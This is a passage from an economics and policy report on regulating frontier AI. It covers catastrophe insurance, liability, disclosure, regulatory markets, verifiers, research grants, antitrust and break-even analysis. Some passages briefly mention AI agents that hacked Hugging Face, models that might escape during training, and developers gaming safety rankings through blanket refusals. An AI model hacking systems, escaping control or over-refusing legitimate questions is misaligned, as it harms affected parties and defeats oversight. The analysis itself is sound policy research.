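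To make developers careful, an insurer has to find out what they do. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout lists several methods insurers can use. They can leave part of each loss with the customer, price each customer's risk separately, monitor its conduct, require safety standards and refuse claims after gross negligence. They can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. Trout finds examples of insurers doing these things, but also of insurers that underpriced risk to win business or encouraged customers to treat compliance as a formality and hide information.

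Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers don't punish developers for neglecting those risks and people judge rare disasters badly. For small accidents and faulty products, customers and the courts already give developers much of the incentive they need to be careful, so insurance has less to add and may only make them less careful.

### A narrow insurance mandate

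Trout therefore proposes requiring a few major developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes. One specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires the cover.

A single insurer wouldn't have to cut prices or ignore bad practices to keep customers. With only a few developers to insure, it could also inspect each one closely. In a mutual, developers would share the cost of each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected. Trout would forbid a developer to meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owns, since it would then be judging its own risk.

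Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from a rule that creates demand for AI insurance. But the company didn't fund the research, and the proposal may not serve its interests, because a monopoly insurer might take business from it.

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor hold enough money to cover the risk itself couldn't release the model. This is a strong remedy for overconfidence, because the developer has to persuade an outsider with money at stake. But it also allows an insurer to block a release, so it is hardly milder than regulation. Weil accepts that it is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

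The amount of cover available also limits what an insurance requirement can do. Trout estimated that about $20 billion is the most any company can buy. If so, a requirement for $100 billion would stop every developer that couldn't supply the rest itself. The United States dealt with this problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required insurance up to a limit and capped the industry's liability. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because it would relieve developers of liability for risks that nobody yet knows how to control, whereas regulators know other ways to make nuclear plants safe.

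### Lessons from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws on the example of insurance against hacking. Cyber insurers had many customers and frequent claims to learn from, but still struggled to work out which precautions prevented losses. They often relied on questionnaires in which customers described their own security. Insurers would have far less data on AI catastrophes.

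Liability can make it harder to learn from accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff, in earlier work with Daniel Woods, found that lawyers often took charge after a hack and discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, because victims might use the report in court. An AI developer facing billions in punitive damages would have a stronger reason to avoid written findings. Greater liability might therefore have to come with a duty to report incidents.

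Insurers' behaviour suggests that they find AI hard to price. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

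Insurers also excluded hacking from general policies and then sold separate cover for it, so an exclusion doesn't prove that a risk is uninsurable. To see whether AI insurers are improving safety, an investigator could check whether developers with better safeguards pay lower premiums, and whether any developer changed a practice to get cover. Either way, policies for faulty chatbots would be weak evidence about catastrophes, because they cover frequent, modest losses, where Trout thinks insurance has least to add.

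### Which failures these tools can cure

Liability works for accidents that have a traceable cause, leave survivors and do no more damage than the developer can pay for. Strict liability would extend it to cases where courts can't judge whether the developer took enough care, and insurance would extend it to developers that couldn't pay on their own. Damages for near misses might cover some larger disasters, if smaller accidents tend to come first. None of these tools can make a developer pay for a catastrophe that nobody survives and that no smaller accident precedes. They also do little about harm spread across so many people that no victim loses enough to sue, or about political disinformation, for which Weil says the law offers no compensation.

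If buyers can't judge safety, a legal duty to compensate them works like a compulsory warranty. Liability helps less with safety research. In the earlier example of a project that costs 10 and is worth 7 to each of two firms, the threat of lawsuits might raise its value to 11 for each, and one of them would pay for it. A project that costs 15 and is worth 11 to each firm would still go undone, although it would be worth 22 to the two together. A mutual insurer that insures both firms could pay for it, since the insurer would benefit from fewer accidents at both.

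Liability can slow a race if courts can make all the competitors pay damages. American judgments may have little effect on a Chinese developer, and Weil doubts that the two countries would agree to enforce each other's. Courts also cannot make a developer pay for the pressure it puts on its rivals. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI then rushes and causes an accident. Meta contributed to the danger, but no court would hold it liable.

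## Checking whether disclosure, certification or research funding would be enough

Liability requires a victim who can sue. Disclosure, certification and research funding can prevent harm before there is a victim, and they usually let the developer decide whether to release a model. The three address different market failures, so an investigator has to know which market-failure argument passed its checks before choosing among these policies.

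### Disclosure

Disclosure is the natural remedy if buyers can't judge safety. It works if:

- someone knows, or can find out, how safe the product is;
- people see the information, believe it and can act on it;
- sellers can't improve their results without improving safety;
- the harm falls on people who will respond to the information.

AI developers score about 41 out of 100 for transparency on average, so they could disclose much more, but a rule that raised the score would achieve little if buyers didn't believe the disclosures.

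Even governments can have trouble getting consumers to believe their warnings. A regulator that thinks a product is dangerous could label it "we would have banned this" and let people choose, yet regulators often ban products instead. Robin Hanson's *Warning Labels as Cheap-Talk* (2003) explains this by treating the label as cheap talk, a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener can't check. If the regulator's interests differ even slightly from the consumer's, the regulator has a reason to exaggerate, and the consumer has a reason to discount what it says.

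Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a user who knew its quality would use it that many times a year. The regulator knows the quality but wants them to use it ten fewer times, because the product does some harm to other people. If users believed exact figures, the regulator would report 60 for a product of quality 70. Users expect this, so they ignore exact figures.

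Users will believe two rough labels, "bad" for products with quality below 70 and "good" for those above. Users who hear "bad" know only that such products average 35, so they use the product 35 times. Users who hear "good" use it 85 times. The regulator wants a product of quality 70 to be used 60 times, and either label leads to usage that is off by 25, so the regulator has no reason to lie about which side of the line a product falls on.

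The regulator wants nobody to use a product of quality 10, but even the worst label leaves people using it 35 times. A regulator with the power to ban would ban this product and many better ones, in this example everything below 44, because users treat the lack of a ban as an endorsement. A product of quality 45 escapes the ban, and people then use it 68 times, since they know only that its quality is between 44 and 92. If users could see quality for themselves, the regulator would ban only products below 20.

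Hanson's main theorem is that when a regulator wants people to use more of a product than they would choose, both the regulator and the public are better off on average if it can't ban anything, because people then take its warnings more seriously. *A Model of Paternalism*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the theorem in plain terms. *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics* (Hanson, 1998), which contains an earlier version of the work, suggests that consumers might gain from a constitutional prohibition on product bans, similar to the constitutional protection of the American press.

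The theorem would apply to a government that wanted its citizens to adopt AI faster. It doesn't cover a regulator that worries about harm to outsiders, since that regulator wants less use than users do. In the example, the power to ban makes users worse off on average but brings use closer to the level that would be best with other people taken into account.

Users in the model distrust the label because they can't check it, so another remedy, milder than a ban, could be for a regulator to publish tests that outsiders can repeat.

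### The record in other industries

In November 1997 a television report used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles. Within two months the county was giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after the grades were introduced. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent because of the grades. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before, but now restaurants with an A took in 5 percent more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

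Restaurants' scores rose almost as much in cities where displaying the grade was optional. A standard format that customers trust may therefore be enough to prompt voluntary disclosure, although the restaurants may also have expected display to become compulsory.

Nearly 30 places later adopted restaurant grading, and the fall in hospital admissions came up in most of the debates. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) rechecked that finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using 26 years of hospital records instead of five. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there was already falling. The original method also showed the same apparent effect in southern counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles was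 still unusually large compared with central and northern California, though not compared with the rest of the south, perhaps because the grades improved restaurants in neighbouring counties.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to rule out that inspectors had simply become more generous. Without those figures, the evidence that diners responded to the grades is still good, but the evidence that kitchens became cleaner is much weaker.

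Disclosure worked more clearly in workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration began sending local newspapers a press release whenever an inspection led to a large fine, generally over $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson used that cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violations themselves, since the inspections behind fines just above and just below it were similar. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within three miles. The agency would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same effect.

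Readers had reason to believe these press releases because inspectors had already verified the facts in them. Johnson also found signs that employers feared workers' reactions more than customers'. AI developers compete hard for staff, so publicity about a developer's failures might change its conduct even if customers ignored it. But AI staff would mostly be acting to protect strangers, whereas the factory workers were protecting themselves.

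Disclosure had disappointing results in heart surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass operations in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in those states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. Because surgeons can decline to operate on risky patients, the study followed a group they couldn't select: everyone who reached hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery.

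Deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point among patients who had the operation. But readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points, from a base of 9.4 percent, among heart attack patients who had already been ill. Hospitals had shifted surgery towards healthier patients, so the published figures improved while sick patients did worse. Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured only the first few years. They add that report cards might avoid the problem if they covered everyone with an illness instead of only those who have an operation.

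An AI developer could similarly improve its position in a ranking that counted only harmful answers by refusing every question that sounded dangerous, including those from doctors and security researchers. A Chinese standard guards against this by requiring a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer (Hadfield and Clark, 2026, *Regulatory Markets*). A developer could also keep its riskiest model out of the ranking, so a disclosure rule would have to say which models it covers.

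### Regulatory markets

Certification helps when buyers would use safety information but can't interpret it. It can also help a government that knows what result it wants but lacks the staff to write technical rules. For the second case, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the required result and licenses private companies as regulators. Each AI developer must hire one, but can choose which and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the government checks their results and can withdraw a licence.

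For example, a government might want to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. It would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose experts try to make a model misbehave. A government panel would license companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model was not vulnerable. The panel would start with that broad principle and add specific measures as it learned which tests worked.

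Licensing private regulators could also ease the shortage of safety research. Developers would have to buy testing, which would give investors a reason to fund better tests. Several countries could license the same regulator, so a developer could meet different national requirements without the governments having to agree on one set of rules.

Clark's employer would be subject to such a system, but the proposal is open about its weaknesses. The main one for frontier AI is the small number of developers. Suppose a private regulator has n equally valuable clients. If it fails a client's model, it loses that client, which is 1/n of its business. If it passes a dangerous model, there is a probability d that the government notices and takes away the licence, which is all of its business. Strictness pays when

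d > 1/n

The government has to catch more than 2 percent of bad decisions when there are 50 clients, and more than 25 percent when there are four. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could not support a competitive market. Trout's single insurer for all frontier developers avoids this problem because developers cannot switch to another insurer.

Private checkers have performed poorly where governments neglected to supervise them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which misjudged risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis and had no formal government oversight. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, for which the aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and lacked the money to check properly. Regulatory markets therefore reduce a government's need for technical experts but don't remove it.

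### Independent verifiers

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns on AI policy, wants certification to be voluntary. A government would set safety goals and authorise expert bodies, called independent verification organisations, to decide how to measure whether companies meet them. A company that passed would receive a seal of approval. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a version in which the company would also get some protection from liability.

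Several American states have taken this up. Virginia's law only orders a study of the idea (Fathom, 2026), while Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a pilot programme, according to Fathom. California's legislature passed a bill that Fathom sponsored (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would go further and require large developers to be audited twice a year, according to the software company Airia. These schemes are too new to have a track record.

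Protecting certified developers from liability could make a voluntary scheme harmful. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, a developer that pays a quarter of the damage spends $50 million on care. If a certificate cut its share to 1 percent, the developer would choose to spend only $10 million. The certificate would make people safer only if the verifier required more than $50 million of care, and a developer that found this too expensive could stay out of the scheme.

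Stout's main objections in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) are that developers would pay the verifiers who assess them, as bond issuers pay rating agencies, and that verifiers would review whole AI systems, although the worst dangers come from people misusing particular capabilities. Stout would rather control access to those capabilities, for example with identity checks like those at banks, and set clear rules against specific kinds of misuse. Verifiers would also need access to private systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so in Stout's view the scheme reorganises state oversight instead of replacing it.

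A government could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common levy. The objection about misuse applies more to a general seal of approval than to Hadfield and Clark's example, which tests for one capability. When the danger comes from a customer, controlling access, as Anthropic does with Mythos, is a more direct remedy. But it can't protect anyone once a developer has published a model's weights, and it wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, because no customer was involved.

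### Grants, tax credits and prizes

Public money is the usual remedy for an under-supplied public good. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that only 2 percent of AI research concerns safety, but a low share doesn't show how much research a grant would add. The amount depends on what the developer would have done without the grant. Suppose a project costs 10 and the government offers a grant of 4.

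| Value of the project to the developer | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 7 | Doesn't go ahead | Goes ahead |
| 3 | Doesn't go ahead | Doesn't go ahead |

In the top row, the grant replaces money the developer would have spent anyway. In the middle row, it corrects the under-supply, and in the bottom row, it is too small to matter. The government can't observe the values in the first column, and a developer has a strong incentive to say it wouldn't go ahead without a grant. Grants are therefore most likely to fund additional research if they go to basic research, work on rare catastrophes and universities, since developers already pay for research that improves their products.

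A tax credit lets companies rather than officials choose the projects, but it also rewards research that companies would have done anyway. If developers spend $600 million on safety research and a 30 percent credit raises that to $700 million, the government gives up $210 million in tax to get $100 million of extra research. Companies may also relabel ordinary product work as safety research. A company that makes no profit gets little benefit unless the government pays out the credit in cash.

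With a prize, the government pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who will succeed. The goal has to be something a judge can test, such as finding flaws deliberately hidden in a set of models. That makes prizes a poor fit for exploratory work, where nobody can yet describe the answer. Entrants also pay their own costs until someone wins. Whichever form the money takes, the government should require the results to be published, because otherwise it may pay for a finding that only one developer can use.

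Research funding achieves less if qualified researchers are scarce, since it may only raise their salaries or move them between employers. OpenAI's safety team had researchers but not enough computing power, and a grant of computing time would help a team in that position more than cash.

The best test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, much as Johnson used the cutoff for fines. If most losing applicants did the work anyway, the grants were replacing private money. The Alignment Project, the research fund led by the British government, could publish the data for such a study.

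Even successful research doesn't make developers use the results. A developer that ignores harm to outsiders could get a method like OpenAI's safety monitoring for free and still refuse to pay for the computing power the method needs. Research funding is enough only if developers want to apply the results.

### Letting rivals agree on safety limits

If developers are racing, the mildest remedy may be to let them agree to stop. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new models looks much like a cartel's agreement to restrict output, which courts usually condemn without considering its benefits. A safety motive may not be a defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

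Present antitrust law is more tolerant of joint research and common testing standards than of agreements to limit the pace of development, so developers could share test methods with much less legal risk. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their antitrust liability to ordinary damages instead of the usual triple damages. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

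Congress could permit such a limit, but whether permission would be enough depends on the kind of race. In a stag hunt, permission and a way for developers to check on each other might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would also need a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, and courts would have to enforce that penalty.

An antitrust exemption also has to cover every developer that could win the race. An agreement made under an American exemption wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and a company outside the agreement gains when its rivals slow down. Companies that discuss release dates could also easily start discussing prices. Congress could limit the exemption to safety measures, require publication of the agreement, have an official attend the meetings and set an expiry date.

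A more basic limit is that companies will agree only to what benefits them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can still keep racing even when the danger is serious. An agreement can remove the pressure that rivals put on each other, but it doesn't make companies consider the harm to everyone else.

Allowing developers to make an agreement would also test the race argument. If Congress allowed one and developers still didn't make it, antitrust law would not have been the main obstacle.

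### When prior approval is the least that would work

An American agency would have to show that prior approval was indispensable. That requires all of the following:

1. Most of the harm would fall on outsiders, so informed buyers would not prevent it.
2. The developer could not pay for the harm, even with insurance, and smaller accidents would probably not come first, so liability would not deter it.
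3. Nobody could reverse the release or contain the damage in time, so audits and access controls afterwards would come too late.
4. At least one developer able to build the model would go ahead despite bad publicity, a failed safety test, the availability of safer methods and any agreement among its rivals.
5. An authority could identify dangerous models beforehand well enough to be useful, and could stop developers from ignoring its decision.

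The fourth condition concerns the least careful developer, so good conduct by the others doesn't settle whether it is met. If every developer would stop after a bad test result, a government could make the test compulsory and leave the decision to them. Prior approval works only if the fifth condition is met. If no test can tell dangerous models from safe ones, an authority that approves models one at a time will let dangerous ones through or block safe ones, and the government has to choose between banning a whole class of models and accepting the risk.

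A travel chatbot that gives bad advice about cancellations doesn't meet any of the first three conditions. A model that could help someone cause an epidemic may meet the first two, but it meets the third only if the developer publishes the weights, because it then can't be withdrawn. A government could therefore require developers to get permission before publishing the weights, but require only an audit before they sell access. If the model might escape or cause serious harm during training, the developer would need permission before training began.

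## Weighing benefits against costs when the harm is rare and very large

A prior-approval rule can meet all five conditions and still cost more than it saves. To check, an analyst forecasts outcomes with and without the rule and puts a value on the difference. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are guesses when nobody has seen the harm before.

### What would happen without the rule

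The baseline is the forecast of what would happen without the rule, including whatever developers would do anyway. Suppose a rule requires eight weeks of safety testing before each release, and a developer would have tested for five. The rule adds only the cost of the other three weeks and the extra flaws that testers find in that time. Counting all eight weeks would overstate both the cost and the benefit.

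The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the EU's AI Act estimated that a company following standard business practice would spend at most about €10,000 per AI system on compliance. It then subtracted roughly a third for work such companies would do without the law, leaving €6,000 to €7,000. It added that the cost would be lower still for makers of high-risk systems, because they would take above-average precautions anyway. That may be right, but then the Act would also prevent less harm, because companies would take some of the precautions without it.

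The baseline should also include other laws. The Commission left out the national AI laws that member states might have passed if the EU had done nothing. Companies would have had to comply with those laws, so counting them would have lowered the estimated net cost of the EU law.

The hardest part of setting a baseline for frontier AI is that developers may be careful only to avoid regulation, as some lighthouse owners may have been. If a developer tests for five weeks only to keep regulators away, the right baseline might be the three weeks it would test without the threat of regulation.

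### Compliance, delay and lost benefits

Compliance costs include staff, audits, computing power for tests and the regulator's own budget. They are the easiest costs of regulation to estimate and may be the smallest.

Delaying a new model deprives users of its improvements in the meantime. If the model is worth $27 billion a year more to its users than the one it replaces, a two-month wait for approval costs them $4.5 billion. If there is one such release a year and compliance costs $500 million, the rule costs $5 billion a year in total. The developer's lost profit would be a poor measure of the cost of delay, because most of the value of an innovation usually goes to other people.

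Society loses benefits, which could include saved lives, when the authority refuses a model or developers never start one. In a set of slides, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asked what one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. The answer was 33 percent for people with little aversion to risk, but 2 percent or less for more cautious people, who gain little from extra consumption once they are rich. If AI also halved death rates, even the cautious would accept about 25 percent, because they consider dying of AI no worse than dying of cancer.

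Jones compares developing AI with never developing it. A rule that delays AI by a month loses only a month of the benefits, but that could still be a lot. About 3 million Americans die each year, so someone who expects AI to halve the death rate should count about 125,000 additional deaths for each month of delay, while someone who expects only better chatbots should count almost none. Beliefs about what AI can do therefore affect the estimated losses from a rule as much as its estimated benefits.

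### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate the risk at the start. A rule's yearly benefit is the fall in the yearly chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm the disaster would do. The rule pays for itself if that is at least as large as its yearly cost, so

needed fall in yearly risk = yearly cost ÷ harm

At $13 million a life, a disaster that kills 100,000 people does $1.3 trillion of harm. Dividing $5 billion by $1.3 trillion gives 0.38 percent, so to break even, the $5 billion rule has to lower the risk of such a disaster by about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is equivalent to preventing one every 260 years.

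No rule removes all of a risk. If this one removes a share e of it, the risk must be at least

yearly cost ÷ (e × harm)

for the rule to pay.

| Deaths in the disaster | Yearly cost of the rule | Needed fall in yearly risk (percentage points) | Yearly risk needed if the rule removes half of it | Yearly risk needed if the rule removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5 billion | 3.8 | 7.7% | 38% |
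| 100,000 | $1 billion | 0.08 | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | $5 billion | 0.38 | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 100,000 | $50 billion | 3.8 | 7.7% | 38% |
| 1 million | $5 billion | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.4% |

The value placed on a life affects the result much less than the number of deaths does. Using the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per life would lower the needed fall in risk from 0.38 to 0.35 points, while assuming a disaster ten times as deadly would lower it to 0.04.

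Timing matters more. If the government pays now but the risk falls only in ten years, discounting raises the required reduction in risk from 0.38 to 0.52 percentage points at 3 percent a year, and to 0.76 points at 7 percent. Preventing smaller accidents lowers the required reduction. If the rule also prevented $2 billion a year of ordinary damage, reducing the risk of disaster would have to justify only the remaining $3 billion, and a reduction of 0.23 points would be enough.

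A rule can also have benefits that exceed its costs and still be the wrong choice. Suppose compulsory audits would cost $500 million a year and lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points, while prior approval would cost $5 billion and lower it by 0.5. Prior approval is better than no rule, since 0.5 percent of $1.3 trillion is $6.5 billion. But choosing it over audits adds $4.5 billion in costs for a further 0.2-point reduction worth $2.6 billion. Audits would leave society $3.4 billion better off, compared with $1.5 billion for prior approval.

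### What break-even analysis leaves open

The calculation settles some arguments. Someone who thinks the disaster has a 0.1 percent chance each year should reject the $5 billion rule, because even removing the whole risk would not justify the cost. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent should accept the rule if it removes 4 percent of the risk. If the chance is 1 percent, the rule has to remove 38 percent of the risk to justify its cost, and the answer depends on whether an authority's tests could catch that share of dangerous models.

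But the calculation can't show which of these people is right about the risk, and neither can a few safe years when the danger is this rare. Surveys of experts only add more opinions. Shulman and Thornley use one such survey in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, but warn that researchers' answers to an earlier one varied implausibly with small changes in wording.

The rule could also increase the risk of disaster, while still costing $5 billion a year, if prior approval held back careful developers and let a careless one abroad take the lead.

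### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only benefits to Americans and uses standard cost-benefit methods. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the combined risk at about 1.85 percent over the next decade, which gives each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one.

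They then estimate that a set of precautions, such as better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases and research on AI safety, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these precautions would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the official range they use. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. With their preferred estimates of a 0.5-point fall in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

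The weak point is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and say it is plausible that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would break even if the risk fell by about 0.06 points, so its benefits could still exceed its costs if the true fall were somewhat smaller than they estimate.

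Only a small part of the proposed spending is for AI. Up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, which would break even if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000 over the decade. That is a low bar for research funding, but it isn't evidence for a rule that delays useful products, because the cost estimate doesn't include the cost of delay.

The case for pandemic precautions is stronger because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly risk of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year. Analysts could make a similar case for an AI rule if it also prevented accidents common enough to count.

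Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks at AI alone. The starting point is again Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the average American produces in a year.

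Jones's main example makes four assumptions:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, at the end of a ten-year period;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

In the model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with other values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, though in a third of the runs it was zero because the risk was small or hard to reduce. Also counting the lives of one future generation, the same size as the present one, raised the average to 18.4 percent.

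These shares look far too high for the assumptions behind them. In the main example, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 a person and lowers the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most in the model, buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. The cause seems to be that the March 2025 version compares the value of a life with one year of spending, although the spending continues for ten years.

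This problem doesn't affect the $100,000 figure, so we can use it in a break-even calculation. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs a total of $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under the assumptions in Jones's main example, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. The spending would be worthwhile if it were three times as effective as Jones assumes, but nobody has measured how effective safety spending is.

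Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has the same gap. In their model, society would give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe completely, even on one of the lowest risk estimates from AI experts. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But real safety research offers a smaller and uncertain reduction in risk, and the model doesn't show what that would cost.

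### When the worst cases dominate

Every calculation so far has assumed a single size of disaster. Including disasters of all sizes can change the answer, depending on how quickly their probability falls as the harm grows. In the invented example below, each disaster is ten times as harmful as the one above it. It is also a hundred times less likely in the "thin tail" columns and ten times less likely in the "fat tail" columns.

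| Harm | Thin tail: yearly chance | Thin tail: expected harm | Fat tail: yearly chance | Fat tail: expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001% | $0.1 billion | 0.01% | $10 billion |

The total never gets much above $11 billion if the tail is thin, so an analyst can safely ignore the worst cases. But with a fat tail, each further row adds $10 billion, and the total depends on how many rows the analyst includes.

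Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance fattens the tails of the probability distribution. People estimate how bad things could get from limited experience, which can't rule out extreme outcomes. Allowing for the chance that the estimates are wrong makes those outcomes more likely than the estimates alone suggest. Weitzman concluded that this effect can easily outweigh the effect of discounting. In the extreme version, called the dismal theorem, the expected loss has no finite value, so standard cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

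William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions, which include both fat tails and strong aversion to risk. Under those assumptions, people would give up almost everything they own to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, but real people accept small risks of death for money. A limit based on something like the value of a statistical life makes the expected loss finite again, but the answer then depends heavily on the limit Weitzman chooses.

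If analysts count only people alive today, the loss from an AI catastrophe has a natural limit. At $13 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans come to about $4,400 trillion. A rule costing $5 billion a year would then break even if it lowered the yearly risk of extinction by about one in 900,000. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. If the rule instead raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by helping a careless foreign developer, that would be enough reason to reject it. Fat tails are a good reason to study the worst cases closely, but a government can't use them to work out which rule makes those cases less likely.

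Counting everyone who might ever live makes this problem worse. Shulman and Thornley reject that approach for government policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices.

### Regulating now or waiting to learn

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends "strategic forbearance", in which governments would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI and collect evidence before writing new rules. Waiting has what economists call option value, because a government can still regulate later, with better information, but may be stuck with a bad rule if it acts now.

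ICLE's model is a 2004 American law on commercial spaceflight, which barred federal rules to protect the people on board until 2023 unless there was a serious incident. The industry grew under it. But passengers had to receive written warnings and give informed consent, and the Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to license launches and protect the general public. The law therefore supports waiting to regulate when informed customers bear the risk, but is closer to a precedent for prior approval when third parties could be harmed.

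A disaster can also remove options, since nobody can bring back the dead or recall published model weights. According to Jones's review of earlier work, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if its harms are irreversible. Gan cites a model by Joshua Gans that supports the opposite conclusion, because people learn about a technology's risks by using it.

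This invented example compares regulating now with waiting. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that frontier AI carries a 2 percent yearly risk of the $1.3 trillion disaster, and a 70 percent chance that it carries none. Suppose also that researchers will find out which is true in three years. Until then, prior approval would cost $5 billion a year and prevent an expected $7.8 billion of harm a year (30% × 2% × $1.3 trillion). Over the three years, regulating now would therefore produce an expected net benefit of $8.4 billion compared with waiting.

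That assumes the government repeals the rule if AI turns out to be safe. If it would keep the rule for another 20 years regardless, regulating now has a 70 percent chance of wasting $100 billion, and waiting is much better. An expiry date can therefore matter more than the exact size of the risk. ICLE itself wants future AI rules to have one. If AI had only a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the expected benefit would be $2.6 billion a year, and waiting would be better even with an expiry date.

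The example also assumes that people will learn the answer before the disaster. As with liability, waiting works badly if no small accidents come first, unless researchers can find the danger in a laboratory. A rule can also prevent learning, for instance by keeping models from outside researchers who would have found their flaws.

### What extra computing power for safety might buy

Few people have tried to estimate how much a specific safety measure would lower the risk. Gan's model of safety research is one attempt. In the scenario described earlier, customers gave up 11.5 percent of their services, or about 2.1 months' worth. If the developer spread that sacrifice evenly over the dangerous period instead of concentrating it early, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57.7 percent rather than 51 percent. Early research does more good because its results lower the risk from then on.

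Larger sacrifices bring smaller returns.

| Services customers give up | Chance of catastrophe if only customers give up computing power | Chance if the developer can also slow its capability research |
|---|---|---|
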